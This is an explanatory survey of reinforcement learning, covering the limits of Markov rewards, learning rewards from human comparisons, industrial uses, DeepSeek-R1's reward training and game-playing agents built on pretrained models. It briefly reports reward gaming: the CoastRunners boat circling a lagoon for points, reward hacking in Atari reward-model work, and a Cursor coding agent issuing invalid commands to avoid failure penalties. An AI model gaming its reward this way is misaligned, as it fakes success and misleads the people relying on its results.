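A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier, so it cannot express some preferences that look sensible. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with any Markov reward.

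Take a game with two states, 1 and 2, which the agent visits in turn whatever it does. In each state it can choose action $a$ or action $b$. The designer accepts exactly two behaviours: $a$ then $b$, or $b$ then $a$. Suppose that some Markov reward makes both of them optimal, and let $Q^*$ be the return after an action when the agent plays as well as possible from then on. An optimal behaviour uses only the highest-valued actions in the states it visits. In state 1, one acceptable behaviour uses $a$ and the other uses $b$, so those actions must be equally good there. The same holds in state 2:

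$$Q^*(1,a) = Q^*(1,b), \qquad Q^*(2,a) = Q^*(2,b)$$

Either action is then optimal in either state, so $a$ then $a$ and $b$ then $b$ are also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude both.

It doesn't help to let one acceptable behaviour earn slightly more than the other. If the agent visits each state once and the rewards there are $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$[r_1(a)+r_2(b)] + [r_1(b)+r_2(a)] = [r_1(a)+r_2(a)] + [r_1(b)+r_2(b)]$$

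The two acceptable behaviours earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so at least one acceptable behaviour must earn no more than one of the unacceptable ones.

The writer of an essay may use British or American spelling but has to be consistent. A reward calculated from each paragraph alone can favour British or American spelling, but not consistency. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) states that no Markov reward can make choosing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy in rock, paper, scissors. If all three moves are optimal, playing rock every time is optimal too.

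Abel and colleagues tested how often no Markov reward can express a task. They picked random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no Markov reward. Rewards could express fewer of the sets when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer may need to know where the agent will work.

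The standard reply is to give the agent a memory. In the two-state game, state 2 becomes two states, "2 after $a$" and "2 after $b$". The designer then gives a reward of 1 for choosing $b$ after $a$ or $a$ after $b$, and 0 for anything else, which makes only the acceptable behaviours optimal. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) takes up this remedy, and Bowling and colleagues agree that it resolves the example. The idea dates back to at least the 1990s, when *Rewarding Behaviors* described an algorithm that reads a rule about past events and automatically adds the necessary memory to the state. A newer version is the reward machine, a small program that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and gives rewards accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward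 machines can express a ranking of behaviours in a two-state game that Markov rewards cannot.

Another solution is to use several rewards at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of policies that don't act at random, some collection of Markov rewards can pick out that set. Two rewards are enough to test for consistent spelling in a two-paragraph essay. One adds a point for British spelling in the first paragraph and subtracts a point for it in the second, and the other does the reverse. The spelling is consistent exactly when neither total is negative.

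Adding memory makes learning harder, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, but consistent spelling requires the agent to remember only one choice. The theorem therefore seriously limits an agent like DQN, which sees only the last few frames, but is a much weaker limit for an agent that can keep notes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* treats the result as a diagnostic tool, since the algorithm that searches for a suitable reward also detects when the agent's representation of the situation may lack information it needs.

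### A boat race the agent doesn't finish

Even when a suitable reward is known to exist, a designer may write down the wrong one, a mistake researchers call reward misspecification. The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets on the route but none for progress along the course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

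The agent learned the task it was given, and a better learner would have found the lagoon sooner. Better algorithms reduce slow learning and poor exploration, but not misspecification. The agent that kept collecting the bonus in Bank Heist is a similar case. Both games already had a score, whereas for a household robot someone would first have to decide how much to penalize a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

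Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could imitate human players, receive human feedback, or practise on many racing games and infer that the aim is usually to finish. They also warned that an agent trained the last way, on games where leaving the road has minor consequences, might assume the same in a setting where the consequences are severe.

### Learning the score from comparisons

People who can't write down a formula for good driving can often tell which of two drivers did better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to train an agent that received no reward from the game. A person watched pairs of video clips of its play, each a second or two long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these choices to predict a reward for each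 moment, and an ordinary RL algorithm trained the agent to maximize the predicted reward.

If $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ are the predicted rewards of two clips, each added up over the whole clip, the model assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}_1}}{e^{\hat{R}_1}+e^{\hat{R}_2}}$$

If the reward model's totals for two clips are 2 and 1, it predicts about a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. The team trained several reward models side by side and, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains, asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. The same survey notes that people may need to judge as little as 1% of an agent's actions, because the reward model judges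 the rest.

Christiano's team tested the method on seven Atari games, using about 5,500 human comparisons per game, or five to eight hours of work at three to five seconds each. The agents improved substantially in most of the games but usually did worse than the same algorithm trained on the real score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because a clip of a second or two is hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the score. Players earn points by overtaking other cars, which rarely happens with random driving. People preferred clips in which the car was catching up, so the agent got useful feedback much earlier.

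People have to keep judging the agent's play as it improves. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had been trained without examples of skilled play, so it did not identify endless rallies as useless. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of human play to the comparisons. Agents trained this way, without game scores, outperformed a purely imitative agent in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two. The paper also reports cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earned a high predicted reward without playing well.

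Human comparisons are a reasonable substitute for a missing score when a person can recognise good work quickly. Judging every episode was impractical for a teacher in BabyAI, and a reward model removes that need. But it doesn't replace the simulator, in which Christiano's agents still played for tens of millions of steps. A two-second clip of a mediator at work also wouldn't show whether the settlement would last.

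### Industrial tasks that do have a score

Some valuable tasks outside games have a measurable goal and a way to practise. RL has worked on these much as it does in Atari, although the agents usually receive measurements instead of screen images.

Video compression is the closest to a game. A compression program decides how much detail to keep in each frame, and a frame that uses too many bits leaves fewer for the rest. In 2022, Amol Mandhane and colleagues at DeepMind trained MuZero to make these decisions for VP9, a format that YouTube uses. It trained on the real compression software, so there was no difference between the simulator and the world. At the same quality, its files were about 6% smaller on average than the standard method's, and DeepMind reported a saving of about 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic.

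The team also avoided having to weigh quality against file size by having the agent compete with its own recent results on the same video. The agent received +1 if it did better than before within the size limit and −1 if it did worse, so the two aims were reduced to a single win or loss.

Learning to control a fusion reactor requires a separate simulator. A tokamak holds extremely hot gas, called plasma, inside a ring of magnetic coils. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a network to set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, using 92 measurements of the plasma. The network learned in a physics simulation, where losing the plasma could not damage the reactor, and then controlled the real machine without further training. Their 2022 paper reports that it produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the chamber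 at once.

People still did much of the work. Physicists chose the target shapes and combined the errors in position, shape and current into one reward. The simulation was inaccurate in some conditions, so the team penalised the agent for entering them. Otherwise, it might have learned to exploit the errors.

Heating and cooling buildings is a harder case because every building is different. Taboga and his co-authors built a test with 6,000 simulated buildings, from houses with two controls to offices with 36. In Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, the reward at each step is

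$$r = -\frac{D}{\tau_T} - w_E\,\frac{E}{\tau_E}$$

where $D$ is the average squared gap between each zone's temperature and its target, and $E$ is the energy used per square metre. The constants $\tau_T$ and $\tau_E$ (tau) bring the two parts to a similar size, and $w_E$ sets how much energy matters. With invented numbers, take two zones that are 1 and 3 degrees off target, which makes $D$ equal to 5. If $\tau_T$ is 5, $E$ equals $\tau_E$ and $w_E$ is 0.5, the reward is −1.5.

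The trade-off that Vamplew and colleagues worry about is a daily problem in building control. Taboga and colleagues write that results depend heavily on the weights, which engineers often tune by hand for each building. Each new building also normally needs its own simulation, and a policy trained for one building rarely works in another. Some policies trained in a carefully adjusted simulation have been deployed directly in real buildings, but Taboga and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred field deployments that found inconsistent savings.

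RL can also work without a simulation if there are good records. In 2022, Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google described live tests of RL in the cooling systems of two commercial sites. The agent learned from data from the existing controls and had to stay within the operators' limits. It saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. Those savings are useful, but they come from only two sites, and the method depended on a system that was already running safely.

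### The "Era of Experience"

In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton concede that agents such as AlphaZero mastered simulated tasks with exact rewards but did not progress to open-ended tasks whose many rewards are hard to define. Systems trained on human data handle a far wider range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton think such systems can't go far beyond what people already know. They expect the next advances to come from agents that learn mainly from their own actions in the world over months or years.

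The essay proposes that such agents get their rewards from measurable consequences, which it calls grounded rewards. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports that it tastes good provides a grounded reward, while someone who approves of the recipe after only reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out. Grounded rewards could also come from exam results, energy use or a patient's heart rate. If a user asks for help getting fit, a neural network would combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a single reward, and gradually adjust the combination based on her comments.

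This handles conflicting aims better than the 2021 paper did, because nobody has to fix the weights in advance. But the reward can still be misspecified. A fitness agent rewarded for steps could recommend so much walking that the user injures her knee. Silver and Sutton reply that her complaints would correct the reward, which is plausible when the harm is visible early and reversible.

The work published since then is narrower in scope than the essay. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a system that discovers its own RL algorithm from the experience of many agents. The algorithm beat hand-designed ones on Atari and also did well on games not used in its discovery, such as those in Procgen. All of that experience came from simulators with scores. The same month, Kai Zhang and colleagues presented "early experience", a method for tasks such as using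 websites, where an agent seldom gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. The agent tries different actions and learns from what happens next, without any reward. This improved on imitation alone in eight test environments, but the agents still began with expert demonstrations. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton is pursuing his own version at Oak Lab.

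A commercial product may be the closest existing thing to what the essay describes. Cursor, a program for writing code, suggests edits that the user can accept or ignore. In September 2025 its developers explained how they train the pretrained model behind these suggestions on users' responses. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

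$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by speaking up only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The developers release a new version, collect responses for an hour or two, and train again. They reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Agents can still exploit grounded rewards, though. When Cursor applied the same approach to a coding agent in 2026, its developers at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command. The agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

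Cursor has no simulator of programmers, but it handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and gets feedback on each within seconds. A large number of users can replace a fast simulator when a task is short and common and mistakes do little harm. A mediator, by contrast, might handle a few dozen disputes a year, and if a settlement collapses in its third year, the reward signal arrives only then.

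## Agents that start from pretrained models

By 2026, developers built most general-purpose agents by first training a network to predict text, images or video that people had made, and then using reward to improve how it acts. The model behind Cursor's suggestions, for example, had trained on a vast amount of code before any user accepted or rejected its work. An Atari agent instead starts with random weights and has to learn everything by trial and error, including how to recognize what is on the screen.

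### Prediction first, reward second

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it after processing the earlier ones. The sum is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that came next. Nobody has to label or score the text, because the right answer at every position is simply the next token.

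The same network can then serve as a policy. The developer puts a description or picture of the situation into the model's context, and the model outputs an action, such as "open the mailbox" or the name of a key. People have written many accounts of someone responding sensibly to a situation, so a network that predicts such text well already produces sensible first actions.

Pretraining makes rewards much easier to find. An agent picking from 10,000 words at random would produce one particular ten-word sentence about once in 10^40 attempts. If a pretrained model gives each right word a probability of 50%, it produces the sentence about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for RL to learn from. Imitating recorded play had the same effect for VPT, a Minecraft agent.

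Pretraining also supplies word meanings and other human conventions, which play alone would never reveal.

### Were the Atari years a detour?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, worked there on Universe, a 2016 project in which agents used a keyboard and mouse to play games and operate web pages. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field's early focus on game-playing agents, including at OpenAI, had been a "misstep". An agent that clicks at random on a web page almost never gets a reward, so it uses a lot of computing power and learns nothing. Karpathy thinks researchers tried to build agents too early, before they had networks with the good representations of the world that language models later provided.

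Shunyu Yao, who led the experiment with invented codes and later joined OpenAI, made a similar argument in his April 2025 essay "The Second Half". He divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. Researchers focused mainly on the algorithm for decades, but he thinks the priors turned out to matter most, although they came from work unrelated to RL.

Yao built an early agent for text adventures on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The agent needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and its skill didn't transfer to others. He concluded from this that prior knowledge from text helps an agent act only if it can also reason in words first. A pretrained model can benefit from such reasoning because it has learned from text how people get from a situation to a decision, and much of that applies to games it has never played. In classical RL, reasoning before acting looks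 like a bad idea because it earns no reward and adds endless useless options.

Richard Sutton holds nearly the opposite view. In an interview with Patel a few weeks before Karpathy's, he argued that a model trained to imitate people has no goal in the world and therefore nothing to check its actions against. He also warned that researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to have trouble moving beyond it.

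Go provides the best evidence for his side. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not need them. It started from random play, learned only by self-play, and after three days of training beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

Every game of Go has a winner, however badly the two players play, so even random self-play produces rewards and learning can start at once. An agent that types random characters into a proof checker has no such opponent to beat, so it will almost never earn a reward. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence that agents can do without human data when rewards are easy to find, but weak evidence about tasks where finding a reward is the main difficulty.

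Sutton also points out that animals learn without imitating text. Karpathy replied that a newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error, and he regards pretraining as a crude substitute for the evolution that produced such abilities. He also criticized the reward stage, comparing it to "sucking supervision through a straw" because a single result at the end is used to adjust every step that led to it.

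### What DeepSeek-R1 learned from reward

The best-documented example of the reward stage is R1-Zero, an experimental version of the reasoning model R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. It worked on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program could check the answer, and received rewards for correct answers in the right format.

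For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm compared the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

It then made every token of an answer more likely if $A_i$ was positive and less likely if it was negative. If four answers earn 1 and twelve earn 0, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for the correct ones and −0.58 for the others. If all 16 fail, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the question. DQN had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge.

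R1-Zero mostly avoided it because of what it had learned in pretraining. Before any reward, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest for school students, on a single attempt. On a problem that it gets right 15.6% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is

$$1 - (1-0.156)^{16} \approx 93\%$$

With a success rate of one in a million, the chance would be 0.0016%. According to the *Nature* version of the paper, reward training raised the AIME score to 77.9%. The answers also became much longer as the model checked and revised its work more often.

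R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in more stages. R1 first imitated a few thousand readable solutions and went through RL. It then imitated about 800,000 more examples, most of them correct answers from an earlier stage, and went through RL again. DeepSeek also found that a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, gained more from imitating R1 than from its own RL. It scored 47.0% on the AIME when RL was applied directly and 72.6% when it was trained on R1's answers instead.

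### New abilities or better odds?

Yang Yue and colleagues asked in April 2025 whether reward training had given such models any ability they lacked before. They let each model try a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The table applies this to two problems, A and B, with invented success rates.

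| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reward training has made this model far more reliable, but the model can no longer solve one problem that it used to solve given enough attempts. Yue's team found a similar pattern in real models. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that current reward training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

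One reply is that the base models were sometimes guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing will find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning correct too, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME up to 1,024 attempts. This seriously weakens the AIME results, but not the whole finding. Yue's team had read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of them, and the pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess doesn't pass the tests.

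Others argue that the training runs were too short and too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems, which raised its average score on logic puzzles by about 55 percentage points. The trained model succeeded every time on some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however often it tried. The range of problems the model could solve grew least where the starting model was already good, as in much of mathematics, which partly agrees with Yue's findings.

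Yiyou Sun and colleagues chose programming puzzles that their model never solved in 128 attempts. The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for complete solutions. When they began with partial credit for each test passed, its scores stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly to almost perfect. Like the twelve milestones for DreamerV3 in Minecraft, partial credit rewarded the model for progress before it could complete the whole task.

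The dispute depends partly on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. A program that presses Atari buttons at random would eventually play a perfect game of Breakout if given enough attempts, but that doesn't mean DQN's training merely sharpened an ability already present. A test with a few hundred attempts is more informative, though a user who gets 256 answers still needs a way to recognise the right one. On balance, the evidence suggests that short training runs on familiar kinds of problem mainly improve reliability, while long runs with partial credit can produce skills that the starting model shows no practical sign of having.

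### Reward training in games

Reward should matter more in games, because text contains little about how far to move a mouse. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues measured each stage of training separately in *Player-1* (2026). They started with pretrained models that could already use a computer, had them imitate 6,044 recordings of gameplay, and then trained them with reward in sixteen small games built for the purpose. These games cover aiming, combat, driving, navigation and menus. Each has a score, and the training randomly changes its colours, camera, layout and control sensitivity.

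| Success on 300 Minecraft tasks | 9 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 9.21% | 7.79% |
| After imitation | 10.54% | 23.38% |
| After reward training | 38.33% | about 41% |

Imitation hardly helped the smaller model, but reward more than tripled its success rate. The number of tasks it completed in at least four of eight attempts rose from 20 to 136. Some of the recordings came from public Minecraft data, so the test was not entirely new to the model, even though Minecraft was not among the sixteen training games.

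The reward stage also used far fewer decisions than DQN. It ran 51,200 episodes of at most 50 turns each, or at most about 2.6 million decisions across all sixteen games, while DQN made about 50 million for each Atari game. The sixteen games have everything that ALE provides, including a simulator and unlimited restarts, so this is Atari-style training in most respects, except that the agent starts from a pretrained model.

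SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, takes the same approach to commercial 3D games. It is built on Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, and follows instructions in ordinary language by watching the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it on recordings of people playing, paired with descriptions of what they were doing, and with RL on tasks whose success a program could check. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 completed roughly twice as many tasks as its predecessor and could follow instructions in games outside its training, such as the Viking survival game *ASKA*.

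After this training, SIMA 2 can practise without new human recordings. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and a Gemini-based judge estimates how well it did. Later versions train on these scored attempts. The judge's estimate replaces the game's score, so a wrong estimate could reward bad play, as the reward models in Atari sometimes did. DeepMind acknowledged that long tasks and precise mouse control remain difficult for the agent. It also acknowledged that the agent has a short memory, because a longer one would slow its responses.

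### Atari games without Atari training

The clearest comparison between the two approaches uses Atari games. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, 30 seconds of play in each of 20 fast Atari games. The models received written instructions and recent frames. The game paused while the model produced each answer, which could contain up to ten actions lasting a tenth of a second each.

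For 16 of the games, agents trained with RL on that one game were publicly available. They ranked first on 14, ahead of every model in the study, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, even though the models had rules, pictures and unlimited time to think. The comparison doesn't show which learns faster, because the RL agents had practised their game at length and the models had not. It also predates GPT-6 Astra.

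Few of the pretrained models' failures came from misunderstanding the games. A later model examined 300 turns and identified 106 failures, of which only four involved exploration or the rules. The largest group, 41 failures, came from misjudging how something was moving. In one turn of Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as travelling down and to the right when it was travelling down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. DQN had no concept of a ball, but it learned to detect direction from four small grey frames because its score depended on it.

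Fu and colleagues tested this more directly with multiple-choice questions about short sequences of frames. The models got between 61% and 100% right when asked what was on the screen, and between 47% and 74% when asked where it was moving. More reasoning didn't consistently help, and earlier frames could mislead them. On 28 turns with errors about where things were, the models repeated such an error 39% of the time when given the full history and 11% when given only the current frame. Some of them had evidently described a car's earlier position instead of its current one.

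### When the game keeps running

Reasoning models can also be slow, a weakness that doesn't show when the game pauses for each response. DQN runs its network once per decision, about 15 times a second, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before each decision. In Pan, Li and colleagues' *The World Won't Wait* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, enough time for DQN to make nearly 300 decisions.

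Performance depends on the age of an action, which is the time between the observation it is based on and the moment it takes effect. In a game of Snake where the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, one model chose a left turn that was correct for the position it had observed, but its answer took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved, and the turn killed it.

In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) isolated the effect of time with 100 small games whose clocks they could slow or stop. Coding agents generated the games, and other agents checked that each could be solved and required timely action. In one game, the player types a code by clicking keys that drift around in three dimensions. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.0% of the games when they paused for it and 9.0% when they ran normally. Its pass rate rose to 17% when the clock ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57%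 at 64 times slower. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, passed nine out of 20.

The study tested no game-trained agent, so it doesn't show that one would have done better. The best evidence on that point is the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with a much smaller model trained on gameplay. Luo and colleagues report that the smaller model, Gamer, has eight billion weights, and their figures imply that the larger one was well ahead when the games paused for the models' moves. The table lists these results with others from the same games, played with and without pauses.

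| Games | Agent | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 generated minigames | GPT-6 Astra | 75.0% | 9.0% |
| The same, with permission to write code | GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 31.0% |
| Four game benchmarks (score) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| The same benchmarks (score) | Gamer, game-trained | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| 103 tasks in a 3D crime game | GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1% | 39.8% |
| 170 tasks in browser games | GPT-6.1 Sol, ordinary harness | 84.1% | 42.9% |
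| The same browser tasks | GPT-6.1 Sol, writing its own controllers | 82.9% | 80.0% |

The version of Gamer in this comparison began as a pretrained model and then trained on about 2,400 hours of recorded gameplay, without reward, so its lead can't be credited to Atari-style learning. It stayed ahead because it is small and fast and trained on so much play. But training on gameplay doesn't guarantee a lead. In the five games of *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.463, while a small policy trained on 1,600 hours of human play averaged 0.168.

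The 3D tasks come from *GTAGym* (2026), where pauses mattered because a target could drive out of range or the police could arrive before the model's next decision. Thinking less can help in such games. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test in the battle game *League of Legends*, GPT-6 Astra completed 25.0% of its tasks when it reasoned little and responded in 7.5 seconds, but 16.7% when it reasoned a lot and took 16.7 seconds. In the 100 minigames, extra reasoning made almost no difference at normal speed but added 17 points when the games paused.

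The last rows of the table suggest that slow models can play fast games. *AutoPILOT* (2026) describes a harness in which the model writes small programs that monitor the screen and act while the model is still thinking. With this harness, GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 2.9 points when the browser games stopped pausing, compared with 41.2 with another harness. For the drifting keyboard, Astra similarly wrote a script that found each key by its picture and clicked it within a fifth of a second. Astra's overall score with code was still far below its paused score, probably because the minigames' designers had tried to rule out solutions that could be programmed in advance. Such scripts work when the model can specify beforehand what to look for, but nobody has yet shown that they can replace a trained policy in a game where that is hard to code.

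People still react clearly faster than agents built on pretrained models, but they don't do better on every timed task. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), people acted every 0.87 seconds in games, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On timed web tasks with detailed and unfamiliar instructions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%.

### Getting faster at a game already finished

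Game learners also improve by repetition, but pretrained agents do this less well than one might expect. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) has language-model agents try to finish games as quickly as possible and compares them with human record holders. The human record for reaching the first badge in *Pokémon Blue* is about 40,000 frames, or 11 minutes. Claude Opus 5 took about 160,000 frames and GPT-5.6 Sol about 283,000. Most models never reached the badge.

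In another version of the test, the agent wrote out a complete list of button presses, watched the result and revised the list, up to 200 times. This removes time pressure and resembles what human speedrunners do over years. On simple platform levels, the best agents came within about 20% of the record.

On one game level, Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven models a slow but successful run of 9,498 frames to improve. None shortened it by more than 12%. Without the example, five out of six models finished about four to five times faster than they had with it, while the sixth failed to reach the goal. This is a small case of what Sutton warns about, since an example can get a weak agent started but also keep a stronger one close to a mediocre solution. The result doesn't establish that human data holds back learning in general, because the example came from another model rather than a person,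 and the agents were revising a plan rather than changing their weights.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Large models tend to plan well but respond slowly, and small policies tend to respond quickly but understand little, so several teams combined them in 2026.

In *TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model breaks a Minecraft goal into an ordered list of short instructions. A much faster network takes the current instruction and recent frames, and outputs keys and camera movements at every step of the game. Wang's team trained the two models separately and then together. Luo and colleagues report that TaskFrame's average success rate in combat was 51%, compared with 31% for an earlier agent that used one model for both jobs. The two agents had similar success rates in mining, where timing matters less.

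*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) shows why such a controller may still need reward. Its developers first taught the controller facts about Minecraft, then trained it to imitate players, but it remained unreliable in menus, where a small cursor error ruins a sequence of clicks. They then had it try the same situation in different ways, checked the outcomes in the game, and trained it to prefer the attempts that worked. Demonstrations seldom contain the controller's own mistakes, so it could learn to correct them only from its own attempts.

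A large pretrained model can help by coaching a faster model instead of playing. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to coach Jev, which picks from a list of legal moves in about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol played better than Jev in five of six kinds of game when the games paused, but when they ran without pausing, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 against Jev's 13.51. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused copies and wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average to 24.19 without changing its weights. That is still poor play, at about a quarter of the target score, and the games supplied text descriptions instead of pixels.

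A simpler measure is for the large model to plan several seconds ahead, so that an action is always ready. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights that queued six seconds of actions completed 11.3% of its tasks, compared with 7.3% for an ordinary set-up. The gain is small because the game keeps changing after the plan is made, so the plan goes out of date just as a late answer does.

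Dividing the work also creates a gap between the two parts. *JEV-Star* (2026) describes a StarCraft II system in which GPT-6 takes about half a minute to update the plan, while Jev chooses actions in under about half a second. The plan improved the results, but it couldn't coordinate individual units. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another healer had already chosen the same patient.
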